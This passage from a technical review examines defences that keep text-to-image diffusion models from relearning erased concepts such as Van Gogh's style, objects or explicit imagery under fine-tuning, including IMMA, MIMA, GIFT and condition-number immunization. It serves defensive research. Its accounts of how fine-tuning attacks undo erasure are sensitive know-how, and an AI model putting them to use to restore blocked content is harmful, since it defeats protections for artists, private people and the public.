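Hardening may still help when the user isn't trying to relearn the erased concept. In a linear layer, the gradient from a picture always lies along the input that the picture produces. The developer has pushed the erasure into directions that eggs and pearls hardly use, so a user who trains on pictures of them will mostly leave it intact. An attacker with photographs of golf balls produces inputs in the same directions as the erasure. The method should therefore work better against accidental return than against deliberate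 relearning.

Aladawi and colleagues tested only whether erased concepts return by accident, though they used demanding data. They erased Van Gogh's style or a golf ball, then fine-tuned the model in stages, starting with the concepts closest in meaning to the erased one and moving to more distant ones. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognized it in at least 30% of pictures and its CLIP score was within 0.02 of the original model's. The table shows the results for a version of ESD that leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, with the classifier's highest recognition rate in brackets.

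| Erased concept | No hardening | Projected gradients | Meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | stage 6 (71.4%) | no revival (28.6%) | stage 7 (35.2%) |
| Golf ball | stage 1 (75.0%) | stage 4 (40.0%) | no revival (22.5%) |

Aladawi and colleagues claim "complete protection" for Van Gogh, but the peak was 28.6%, just under the threshold of 30%. They also report the best value of $\gamma$ for each concept. With their recommended default of 0.7, the golf ball came back at stage 3. They conclude that projection suits styles and meta-unlearning suits objects, but one style and one object are too few to establish that rule. Projection's advantage in time and memory is clearer, at six minutes and 12 GB compared with about two hours and over 40 GB for meta-unlearning.

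The 100 extra steps of erasure probably don't explain all of the benefit without the projection. With other sports balls as retain concepts and $\gamma$ at 0.3 or 0.5, the golf ball came back at stage 1, just as it had without hardening. With ping-pong balls and pearls as retain concepts at the same settings, it didn't come back until stages 2 and 3. On another version of ESD, which changes only the cross-attention layers, the golf ball returned at stage 4 with or without hardening, at every setting.

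### Different assumptions about later training

Each of the three methods protects against the kind of training its designers anticipated. Meta-unlearning simulates an attacker who has images of the erased concept and trains for a few steps. ResAlign covers a wide range of settings but assumes the user's fine-tuning stays close to the released weights. Projected gradient unlearning makes no assumption about the number of steps or the optimizer, but the developer has to guess which harmless concepts lie closest to the erased one.

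| Method | Accidental return | Deliberate relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-unlearning | Tested on five harmless subjects, none of them people | Tested on nude pictures alone, for up to 300 steps |
| ResAlign | Tested on two large collections and four customization methods | Tested on mixtures of harmless and sexual pictures |
| Projected gradient unlearning | Tested on concepts close to the erased one | No test on pictures of the erased concept |

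The percentages from these tests aren't directly comparable. The original Stable Diffusion scores 97.2% on the nudity prompts that Gao and colleagues used but 36.0% on those that Li, Gu and colleagues used, so meta-unlearning's 5.0% and ResAlign's 6.9% after benign training can't be used to judge which method is safer.

For a developer worried about ordinary users, ResAlign has the broadest support. Against attackers, all three offer less protection than IMMA's results on objects might suggest, although those results came from a short LoRA attack that matched the simulation. Others have since designed attacks specifically to reverse erasure. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces DiMRA, which reversed leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning, and a defence against it. Li, Gu and colleagues doubt that perfect resistance to harmful data is possible.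 An attacker can treat the erased concept as a new one, and pretrained diffusion models learn new concepts very well from a few pictures.

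## 2024–2025: several concepts at once, and the cost to ordinary users

Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA mostly on one concept at a time, but a developer might want to block hundreds of painters, thousands of private faces and several kinds of explicit image in the same release. Immunization can also spoil harmless projects, and most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm. If ten out of 1,000 people who fine-tune a model are malicious, a method that stops half of the attacks but spoils one in twenty harmless projects prevents five misuses and ruins about 50 harmless projects.

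MIMA, from December 2024, immunizes a model against malicious fine-tuning on two or three concepts at once. GIFT, from July 2025, handles a single concept but adds training to keep the model useful for ordinary users.

### Immunizing against one concept after another

Zheng and Yeh also designed MIMA. For comparison, they ran IMMA against a car, a castle and a guitar, one after another, and used CLIP to measure the similarity between pictures made with and without immunization. Similarity dropped for the target concepts, as intended, but it also dropped for other concepts. Even one round can do substantial harm to other concepts, since IMMA had lowered a classifier's accuracy on other objects from 70.6% to 49.3%.

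A developer can immunize a model against several concepts in two simple ways. Joint training immunizes against all the target concepts at once. Composing immunizes against each concept separately and merges the weights at the end. But the developer never trains the merged model, so weights that each resisted one concept may resist none once combined. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* describes MIMA, which merges the weights inside the training loop.

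### How MIMA merges weights

Each round of MIMA simulates a separate attack for every concept. Attack $n$ produces a version $W_n$ of the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. A merging step combines these versions into one matrix $\phi$, as though a single attacker had learned all the concepts. The outer step then changes the model to raise the loss on every concept.

Simply averaging the versions would dilute what each attack had learned. MIMA solves a small optimization problem instead:

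$$\phi^\star = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \lVert C_{\text{reg}}\,\phi - C_{\text{reg}}\,W^p \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\phi = O^\star$$

$W^p$ is the pretrained matrix. The rows of $C$ are the text vectors of the target concepts' prompts, and each row of $O^\star$ is the output that the concept's own version $W_n$ gives for that vector. $C_{\text{reg}}$ holds the text vectors of other prompts. The merged matrix therefore has to give each target concept exactly the output its own attack produced, while changing the outputs for the other prompts as little as possible. With $Q = C_{\text{reg}}^{\top} C_{\text{reg}}$, the solution is

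$$\phi^\star = W^p + B\,(O^\star - C W^p), \qquad B = Q^{-1}C^{\top}\left(C Q^{-1} C^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

In a small example, text vectors have three components, the layer has one output, and $Q$ is the identity matrix. The pretrained weights are $(1, 1, 1)$, and the two concepts have the text vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. The first attack ends at the weights $(3, 1, 1)$ and the second at $(1, 2, 1)$, and each gives its own concept the output 3. Averaging the two sets of weights gives $(2, 1.5, 1)$, which produces the wrong output for both concepts, 2 and 3.5. The formula gives $(3, 0, 1)$, which produces 3 for both.

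Merging can also affect other words. In the example, the output for a word with the vector $(0, 0, 1)$ stays at 1, but the output for a word with the vector $(0, 1, 1)$ drops from 2 to 1 because the word shares a component with the second concept. MIMA can reduce such side effects for words it includes in $C_{\text{reg}}$, but can't always eliminate them.

### Why the merge has to be differentiable

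The outer step measures the loss of the merged model, whose weights depend on the separate attacks. To improve the defence, the algorithm has to compute how a change in one attack's weights would change the merged weights, and through them the loss. If the merge were a separate program that returned only the merged weights, the chain of derivatives would break there.

The formula provides the missing derivative because $\phi^\star$ depends linearly on $O^\star$. In the example, raising the first concept's output by 1 changes the merged weights by $(1, -1, 0)$, the first column of $B$, and raising the second's by 1 changes them by $(0, 1, 0)$, the second column. In general, if $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\phi^\star$, then $B^{\top}G$ is its gradient with respect to $O^\star$, and ordinary backpropagation continues from there.

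The exact constraints also limit how many concepts the method can protect. Each concept adds rows to $C$, but text vectors have a fixed length, 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A matrix can give arbitrary outputs for at most 768 linearly independent text vectors, and each prompt contributes several vectors. Well before that limit, each new concept would leave less freedom to preserve the others. Zheng and Yeh tested at most three concepts, so their results provide little evidence of how the method would handle hundreds.

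### Results for two and three concepts

Zheng and Yeh tested relearning on objects by erasing the concepts with UCE, immunizing the model, and letting an attacker relearn the concepts with LoRA. They used five groups of two objects and five groups of three. The table shows the SGR, in percent, averaged over the groups.

| Method | Two: CLIP | Two: DINO | Two: 1 − LPIPS | Three: CLIP | Three: DINO | Three: 1 − LPIPS |
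|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Composing | 4.8 | 24.4 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| MIMA | 11.1 | 48.1 | 27.6 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 24.5 |

MIMA was clearly better than both alternatives. When the number of concepts rose from two to three, Composing lost about half of its protection on DINO, while MIMA lost a little under a third. The two-concept and three-concept groups contain different objects, so the drop isn't purely the effect of adding a concept. MIMA's DINO results ranged from 55.2% for the parachute and the tench to 22.9% for the church, the French horn and the golf ball. Zheng and Yeh ran each experiment once, with a fixed random seed, so we can't tell how much of this range is due to chance.

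For three groups of three objects, they also used an image classifier to count how often the objects appeared. Before the attack, it found the erased objects in 1.9% of pictures. The second column below gives the percentage after LoRA training, and the third gives the accuracy on the seven objects outside the group.

| Model | Erased objects, relearned | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Erased but not immunized | 39.0 | 81.7 |
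| Joint training | 15.6 | 83.9 |
| Composing | 17.6 | 78.7 |
| MIMA | 1.4 | 77.1 |

Under MIMA, this attack recovered almost nothing. The other objects lost 4.6 percentage points, much less than the 21.3 points they lost under IMMA. However, the two experiments began with different erasure methods, UCE for MIMA and ESD for IMMA, so merging can't account for the whole difference. Joint training did no harm to the other objects in the UCE experiment, which suggests that the setup itself was less damaging. In that experiment, MIMA protected much better than joint training but harmed the other objects somewhat more. The loss under MIMA also varied by group, from 0.8 to 7.3 points.

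Joint training cut the relearned objects by more than half, as measured by the classifier, but its SGR was close to zero, which on its own would suggest that the method is nearly useless. A picture can apparently lose the features that identify a gas pump and still score as similar to the reference pictures under CLIP or DINO.

In another set of tests, the attacker taught the model new subjects using Textual Inversion, DreamBooth, DreamBooth LoRA or Custom Diffusion. Custom Diffusion mainly trains the key and value matrices and can learn several subjects together. In the sample pictures, none of the four methods reproduces the subjects in the photographs. In one example, Custom Diffusion should have reproduced a particular cat and a particular flower, but the immunized model drew a black cat and gave the flower the wrong colour. This kind of failure would be enough to protect somebody's face,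 because a stranger's face in its place does the person little harm. But it would be useless against pornography, since the attacker may not care which body appears.

MIMA takes little enough compute to be practical for a handful of concepts. Each step with three concepts took about 2.6 seconds on an Nvidia A100, so the 300 steps for relearning would take about 13 minutes. Robustness is the more serious limitation. For painting styles, Li and colleagues measured an average SGR of 20.8% when the attacker matched MIMA's assumptions, but protection shrank, sometimes below zero, when the attacker departed from them.

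### What GIFT adds

In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the damage that immunization does to harmless uses. They combine three losses. One raises the diffusion loss on forbidden pictures, as IMMA does. Another disrupts the denoiser's internal response to those pictures. The third is the ordinary diffusion loss on safe pictures, which training lowers so that the model still draws them well.

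Raising the loss on forbidden pictures affects what the model produces, but information about the concept may survive inside the network. Abdalla and colleagues explain this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $x$ is the input, $z$ the activations of an inner layer and $y$ the output, then

$$\mathrm{MI}(x; z) \geq \mathrm{MI}(x; y)$$

because the output can't contain information about the input that the layers before it have lost. Making the output uninformative therefore doesn't guarantee that the inner layers are uninformative too, and an attacker's fine-tuning could reconnect the two.

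Their remedy comes from RepNoise, a defence for language models introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024). According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), RepNoise weakens the model's predictions on harmful text, preserves its abilities on harmless tasks, and pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise. GIFT carries all three parts over to pictures. Its immunization loss is

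$$L_{\text{immunize}} = -L(x_m, c_m; \theta) + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\left(z^{(j)}, \epsilon^{(j)}\right)$$

where $x_m$ and $c_m$ are a forbidden picture and its prompt, $L$ is the diffusion loss, $z^{(j)}$ holds the activations of layer $j$, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The noise $\epsilon^{(j)}$ is random but has the same mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ as the activations. $\beta$ sets the weight of the noise term.

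In spite of the name, this term doesn't exactly make activations random. For a single activation $z_i$, the average squared distance from freshly drawn noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z_i - \epsilon_i)^2\right] = (z_i - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Training can lower this loss by moving $z_i$ towards the mean. If a layer has the activations 1 and 3, the mean is 2, and the loss pulls both numbers towards 2. This flattens the response to a forbidden picture until its parts differ little from one another. Flattening may remove information as effectively as noise would, but it also explains why the method needs safe pictures to preserve the rest of the model.

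RepNoise also noises only the harmful answer and not the question before it, because noising both sends the model contradictory signals and makes training less stable. GIFT's formula lacks this safeguard and applies its loss to all the activations, so if the forbidden object is on a beach, the sand gets the same treatment as the object. Training on safe pictures then has to restore the model's ability to draw beaches.

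### An algorithm without an attacker

GIFT's published algorithm alternates two kinds of step:

1. In a preservation step, draw safe pictures with their prompts and train all the denoiser's weights $\theta$ to lower the ordinary diffusion loss $L_P$.
2. In an immunization step, draw forbidden pictures, compute $L_I = L_{\text{immunize}}$, and train only the cross-attention weights $\psi$ to lower it.

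Abdalla and colleagues describe GIFT as bi-level optimization, with preservation as the inner problem and immunization as the outer one. But neither step imitates an attacker's fine-tuning, as IMMA's inner problem does. GIFT therefore can't overfit to one simulated fine-tuning method, and a developer doesn't need separate immunizations for DreamBooth and LoRA. However, GIFT's training also doesn't include a check on whether fine-tuning would bring the concept back.

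Abdalla and colleagues credit the alternation with a special benefit. Write $g_P$ and $g_I$ for the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights, $H_I$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $L_I$, and $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_I$ for the two learning rates. After one step of each kind, the cross-attention weights are approximately

$$\psi'' \approx \psi - \alpha_P\, g_P - \alpha_I\, g_I + \alpha_P \alpha_I\, H_I\, g_P$$

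They argue that the last term coordinates the two goals by making the immunization step account for the preservation step before it, and that this significantly improves retention of safe concepts.

The term does arise in GIFT, but it also arises whenever one gradient step follows another, because the second step starts from slightly different weights and so has a slightly different gradient. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derive the same kind of term for consecutive steps of plain gradient descent. Any alternating scheme therefore produces it. Adding the two losses and taking two ordinary steps on the sum would produce it too, along with some other terms.

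A model with a single weight illustrates the size of the effect. Let the safe loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$ and the immunization loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + 2)^2$, and start at $\theta = 0$ with both learning rates at 0.1. The preservation step moves the weight to 0.2. The immunization gradient there is 2.2 rather than 2, so the next step moves the weight to −0.02. If both gradients had been computed at $\theta = 0$, the steps would have cancelled and left the weight at 0. The difference of −0.02 is the second-order term, about a tenth the size of either step.

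In this example, the term also pushes the weight away from 2, where the safe loss is lowest. In general, the term changes the safe loss by about $\alpha_P\alpha_I\, g_P^{\top} H_I\, g_P$, so it lowers that loss only if the immunization loss curves downwards along $g_P$. The part of GIFT's loss that maximizes the diffusion loss may often curve downwards, since flipping the sign of an upward curve has that effect, but the noise term may curve upwards.

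There is a better argument for some coordination between the two steps over a longer run. The next preservation step contributes the mirror-image term $H_P\, g_I$, and the sum of the two terms points in the direction that increases $g_P^{\top} g_I$. This would lead training towards weights where the two goals conflict less. Nichol and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for batches from the same task, whose order doesn't matter. MAML gets both terms from a single pair of steps by differentiating through the inner one, which GIFT doesn't do. But any method that alternates between the two goals would get whatever benefit the alternation brings. The safe pictures are a simpler explanation for GIFT's gentler treatment of safe concepts.

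### GIFT against IMMA on objects

Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the main comparison with IMMA, they chose 26 objects with more than eight photographs each and gave the defender and the attacker separate photographs. GIFT also received 500 safe pictures per object, generated from prompts for the object's general category. The attacker used DreamBooth.

After attacks on the forbidden objects, GIFT's CLIP and LPIPS scores mostly fell between the undefended model's and IMMA's. IMMA therefore gave somewhat stronger protection on average, though GIFT did better on some objects, such as a tortoise plushie. Abdalla and colleagues don't regard the gap as a weakness, because they wanted a less aggressive method.

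GIFT interfered less than IMMA when a user taught the immunized model something harmless. In one example, models were immunized against the tortoise plushie and then taught a particular bass guitar with DreamBooth. The GIFT model learned the guitar much better than the IMMA model. Averaged over the 26 immunized models, GIFT's scores on safe concepts stayed close to the undefended model's throughout fine-tuning, while IMMA's were much lower.

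This is a more useful test of benign customization than the RSGR that Zheng and Yeh used for IMMA, because it includes an undefended model learning the same subject. But CLIP is a weak measure here because it compares the picture with the prompt, so any bass guitar on a beach can score well, even if it isn't the user's. LPIPS is more relevant because it can detect differences in appearance that the prompt doesn't mention.

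### Van Gogh after 600 steps

For painting styles, Abdalla and colleagues generated 40 pictures for each of ten artists and split them equally between defender and attacker. They then asked the attacked models for a painting of a cat in the artist's style. This prompt tests whether a model can apply the style to a new subject or has only memorized the training pictures.

A model erased with ESD could paint a Van Gogh cat again after 100 steps of fine-tuning, while the IMMA model kept producing pure noise. GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. After that, the model began to produce pictures that looked like Van Goghs, but they resembled the attacker's training pictures and didn't show the cat. Over all ten artists, GIFT's pictures matched the prompt far less well than ESD's. They were less similar to the training pictures than ESD's, but slightly more similar than IMMA's.

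Copying is a partial success for the defence, because a forger who wants new paintings gains little from a model that reproduces the 20 pictures he already has. But 600 steps is a short delay, about three minutes on one A100 at the speed Ruiz and colleagues gave for DreamBooth. A larger collection would also be harder to memorize and might force the model to learn the style instead, a possibility that the test with 20 pictures doesn't rule out.

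IMMA's pure noise is surprising because, in Zheng and Yeh's own tests, images from a model immunized against DreamBooth kept most of their likeness to new subjects, with an average SGR of only 12% on DINO. The two projects used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different concepts, and Abdalla and colleagues may also have applied IMMA more strongly than Zheng and Yeh did. That would make IMMA look better at blocking and worse for ordinary users, so the size of GIFT's advantage on safe concepts is uncertain.

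### Explicit images and the barn

The explicit-content test used 40 pornographic pictures, again divided between defender and attacker. Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned each protected model once on a safe concept and once on the explicit pictures, and show results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. With ESD, the model learned both. IMMA blocked the explicit pictures but damaged the safe concept, and IMMA combined with ESD neither blocked the explicit pictures nor preserved the safe concept. With GIFT, the model produced noisy or failed pictures for the explicit prompts and still learned the safe concept.

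Abdalla and colleagues then trained the GIFT model for another 1,000 steps on an ordinary prompt, a photograph of a barn and mountains. This improved the safe concept and, more surprisingly, strengthened the model's resistance to explicit content. They offer no explanation for the second effect. In other erased models, harmless training had tended to help forbidden concepts return. The extra training may let the rest of the denoiser adjust to the altered cross-attention layers, so that harmful features no longer reach the output. A simpler possibility is that the improvement depends on this prompt or these samples. Repeating the experiment with other prompts and counting explicit pictures would help to decide between these explanations.

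Abdalla and colleagues also tested a LoRA attack, keeping the immunization procedure the same. LoRA restored the erased concept in an ESD model but not in the GIFT model. GIFT doesn't simulate any attack, so its protection should transfer between attack methods in this way. The evidence is again a set of sample pictures, which show that transfer can happen but don't measure how often.

### The bill for ordinary users

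If immunization makes a model's ordinary pictures worse, it affects everyone who downloads the model, including people who never fine-tune it. Damage to customization affects fewer people, but it can remove their whole reason for downloading the weights. The table shows what kind of evidence exists for each method.

| Cost | IMMA | MIMA | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse ordinary pictures | Accuracy on other objects fell by 21.3 points | Accuracy on other objects fell by 4.6 points | Scores on safe concepts close to the undefended model's |
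| Worse benign customization | Much lower scores than GIFT in Abdalla and colleagues' test | Assessed indirectly, with a version of RSGR | Measured for objects, illustrated for models protected against explicit content |
| Harm to visually related concepts | Not separated from harm to other concepts | Not separated from harm to other concepts | Conceded but not measured |

The best numbers for ordinary pictures come from the object classifier, but they cover only ten kinds of object. Classification accuracy also leaves out much of what users care about. A church with a crooked tower and smeared windows still counts as a church, so quality may have fallen more than accuracy.

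For customization, MIMA's evidence has the same weakness as IMMA's, because Zheng and Yeh chose MIMA's settings to balance protection with a multi-concept version of RSGR. GIFT comes close to the undefended model on unrelated objects, by the measures its designers chose. ResAlign's small losses on harmless subjects are still the clearest figures on the cost to ordinary users. But ResAlign mainly prevents harmless training from undoing erasure, so a method strong enough to stop attackers may cause larger losses.

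Users would probably notice the greatest harm when working with concepts related to the blocked ones. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT may damage safe pictures that share visual features with unsafe ones, but their published example pairs a forbidden tortoise plushie with a bass guitar, which has little in common with it. A harder test would be to immunize a model against one plushie and then teach it another. Equivalent tests would teach medical illustrations after immunizing against explicit content, or a painter with similarly thick brushstrokes after immunizing against Van Gogh. The averages for IMMA and MIMA don't isolate this harm either, because they mix near and distant objects.

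The developer also has to collect examples of everything the model shouldn't learn. GIFT used only 20 pictures for a style and 20 for pornography, and the model itself can generate the safe pictures. But 20 pornographic pictures can hardly represent everything an attacker might want. Abdalla and colleagues warn that representative examples of unsafe concepts may be hard to collect, and *Representation Noising* reports that the number of samples had a major effect on how well its defence worked.

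Developers can't always get the examples they need to immunize a model against a concept. A model that can already imitate Van Gogh can generate the examples for its own immunization, but it can't do that for a young illustrator whose work wasn't in its training data. To protect a private person, the developer would need photographs of that person and a reason to think somebody might target them. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so a developer can't simply collect them for immunization, even though this is the most important material to block.

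## 2025–2026: when is harmful fine-tuning slow?

IMMA, SOPHON and GIFT each chose a loss, trained against it and measured what an attacker could still learn. Their results apply to the concepts, models and attacks they tested, and don't explain when immunization is possible. In 2025, Zheng et al. offered the first formal account of when it is, treating immunization as a way to slow harmful fine-tuning. Gradient descent reaches the minimum faster on some loss surfaces than on others, and the released weights help determine which kind the attacker faces.

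### Curvature and speed

A loss surface can curve sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$, measure the sharpest and gentlest curvature, and their ratio is the condition number, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$.

A high condition number can slow training because the same learning rate has to work for every direction. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$ has two weights and a condition number of 100. A learning rate above 0.02 makes $a$ overshoot further with every step. At 0.01, one step brings $a$ to its best value of zero, but $b$ shrinks by only 1% per step, so after 50 steps it is still at 61% of its starting value.

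Zheng et al. build on a standard result for losses that curve upwards in every direction. If $w_t$ are the attacker's weights after $t$ steps and $w^\star$ are the best weights, gradient descent with a suitable fixed learning rate satisfies

$$\lVert w_t - w^\star \rVert^2 \leq \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^\star \rVert^2$$

After an attacker trains for 50 steps, at most about 0.5% of the initial squared distance remains if the condition number is 10 ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). If it is 1,000, as much as 95% may remain ($0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$). The number of steps needed to bring the bound down to a given value grows roughly in proportion to the condition number $\kappa$.

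### A definition for linear models

The attack in this analysis is much simpler than DreamBooth or LoRA. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers. The attacker leaves the extractor alone and trains only a linear layer on top of it, which is called linear probing. The extractor is linear too, and multiplies each input by a square matrix $\theta$. If the rows of $X_H$ are the inputs of the harmful task and $Y$ holds the correct answers, the attacker looks for the $w$ that minimizes $\lVert X_H \theta w - Y \rVert^2$. Apart from a constant factor, which cancels in the condition number, the Hessian of this loss is

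$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\, \theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H$$

$K_H$ is the covariance matrix of the harmful inputs and describes how strongly they vary in each direction. The labels $Y$ don't appear in the Hessian, so the defender needs harmful inputs but not their labels.

With $H_P$ as the same matrix for the pretraining task and $I$ as the identity matrix, Zheng et al. call an extractor $\theta^I$ immunized if it meets three conditions:

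1. The harmful task is much worse conditioned than on the raw inputs: $\kappa(H_H(\theta^I)) \gg \kappa(H_H(I))$.
2. The pretraining task is no worse conditioned than on the raw inputs: $\kappa(H_P(\theta^I)) \leq \kappa(H_P(I))$.
3. The model still performs about as well on the pretraining task.

The comparison with raw inputs resembles Henderson and colleagues' comparison with random weights. In both cases, the attacker's alternative is to do without the released model. The second condition covers only the pretraining task because the framework has no other harmless task. The definition therefore doesn't cover users who want to teach the model something new.

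The first condition concerns only speed. If $\theta$ is invertible, the extractor loses no information, and the attacker's best linear layer performs the harmful task as well as it would have without immunization. The attacker could also skip gradient descent and compute that layer with a textbook formula. Full fine-tuning of a deep network has no such formula, so slowing gradient descent could matter more there.

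### When the two tasks are too alike

The defender has only one extractor for both tasks, so it can make the harmful task harder without affecting the pretraining task only if the two tasks' data differ. Zheng et al. describe this difference using the angles between the main directions in which the two sets of inputs vary. They write that if these directions coincide and have the same order of importance, no extractor can maximize one condition number while minimizing the other.

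A small example shows where this is right and where it goes too far. Suppose the inputs have two components and the pretraining data have $K_P = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, which has a condition number of 100. The extractor $\theta = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$ shrinks the first component to a tenth. This turns the pretraining Hessian into the identity matrix, whose condition number is 1, the best possible value. The effect on the harmful task depends on its data:

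| Harmful data, $K_H$ | Condition number on raw inputs | With the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ | 100 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ | 2 | 50 |

When the harmful data vary most where the pretraining data vary least, a change that helps one task hurts the other. When the two covariance matrices are equal, the extractor helps the harmful task exactly as much as the pretraining task. With $K_H = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the main directions also coincide and have the same order, but the extractor still satisfies the definition. It makes the harmful task's condition number 25 times larger and the pretraining task's 100 times smaller.

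Alignment therefore doesn't rule out immunization in this setting, but proportional covariance matrices do, because $H_H$ is then a multiple of $H_P$ for every extractor and the two condition numbers are always equal. In general, $\kappa(H_H)$ is at most $\kappa(H_P)$ times the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $K_P^{-1}K_H$. For the three rows of the table, this ratio is 10,000, 1 and 50.

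This limit suggests why immunization might damage concepts close to the forbidden one. If pictures of one woman vary in much the same ways as pictures of other women, a linear extractor can't slow training on her face much without also slowing it on theirs. A deep network can do more than stretch and rotate its features, so for image models the limit is a reason to suspect this damage but doesn't prove it.

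### Two regularizers

To find such an extractor, Zheng et al. add two terms, called regularizers, to the pretraining loss. For a matrix $S$ of full rank, with $\overline{\sigma^2}$ as the average of its squared singular values, the regularizers are

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(S) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}$$

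Lowering $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ pulls the largest singular value towards the rest, and lowering $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ pushes the smallest one away from them. If the singular values are 3 and 1, the average square is 5, so $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ is 2 and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ is 0.5. If they are 5 and 1, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ rises to 6 and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ falls to 0.17. The defender minimizes

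$$L_P(\omega, \theta) + \lambda_P\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(H_P(\theta)) + \lambda_H\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(H_H(\theta))$$

where $L_P$ is the pretraining loss, $\omega$ is the pretraining task's own linear layer, and $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_H$ set the balance. Unlike IMMA, this involves no simulated attacker.

Zheng et al. prove that a sufficiently small gradient step on either regularizer moves the corresponding condition number in the intended direction, provided that the singular value in question is unique. So that the proof also holds for updates of $\theta$, the algorithm multiplies each regularizer's gradient by the inverse of the corresponding covariance matrix. The guarantee covers each regularizer separately, but training adds the gradients of all three terms, and Zheng et al. acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold for the combined update.

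### House prices, digits and cars

The first experiment used house records with 79 features. The pretraining task was to predict lot size, and the harmful task was to predict sale price. The second experiment used handwritten digits, and each task was to recognize one digit, such as 3. Pairing one digit as the harmful task with another as the pretraining task gave 90 ordered pairs. The table shows the factor by which each method changed the condition number, so a successful defence has a large factor for the harmful task and a small one for pretraining.

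| Method | Houses, harmful | Houses, pretraining | Digits, harmful | Digits, pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
| A linear version of IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Optimizing $\kappa$ directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Both regularizers | 18.9 | 0.053 | 6.3 | 0.15 |

Only the two regularizers together made the harmful task much harder and the pretraining task much easier in both experiments. They also succeeded on all 90 pairs of digits, while directly optimizing the condition number failed on 32.

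Zheng et al. summarize each result as the relative immunization ratio (RIR), the harmful factor divided by the pretraining factor. On the house data, it is 356 for their method and 93 for direct optimization. Direct optimization made the harmful task only 1.5 times worse conditioned, and the rest of its score comes from making pretraining easier. RIR can therefore be high when there is little protection, as can RSGR, the earlier measure for IMMA.

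The remaining experiments used deep networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The attacker wanted to identify car models or the country where a picture was taken, and again trained only a linear layer. The defender changed only the last blocks of each network.

| Network and harmful task | Harmful factor | Pretraining factor | ImageNet accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, car models | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
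| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, car models | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The vision transformer (ViT) became harder to misuse and slightly more accurate, but ResNet18 lost up to 5.9 points of accuracy. The protection is modest by the theory's measure. The number of steps in the bound is proportional to the condition number, so a factor of 2.4 corresponds to 2.4 times as many steps, and training a single linear layer takes little compute anyway.

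None of these experiments involves image generation. They are all regression or classification, and the attacker never changes the inside of the network, as LoRA and DreamBooth do. (Li and colleagues, who call the method CONDNUM, later found that its protection weakened when the attacker changed the data or the optimizer.)

### A slow bound with a fast attacker

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) object that the framework's convergence bound sets a maximum on the attacker's distance from the goal but no minimum, so the attacker may converge faster than the bound suggests. A low condition number guarantees fast convergence at the right learning rate, so slow convergence at that rate requires a high one. But a high condition number doesn't guarantee slow convergence.

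The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1000a^2 + b^2)$ has a condition number of 1,000. An attacker who starts at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.001 reaches the minimum in one step, although the bound allows 95% of the squared distance to remain after 50 steps. One step is enough because the starting error happens to lie only in the sharply curved direction.

Even without that luck, distance between weights is a poor measure of what the model has learned. From $a = b = 1$, the loss starts at 500.5. One step sets $a$ to zero and leaves $b$ at 0.999, so the loss drops to 0.499. The attacker has removed 99.9% of the loss, but the squared distance to the minimum has only halved. If the sharply curved directions control most of what makes a picture look like a Van Gogh, the slow ones may affect only details that the attacker doesn't care about.

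### Steepness as well as curvature

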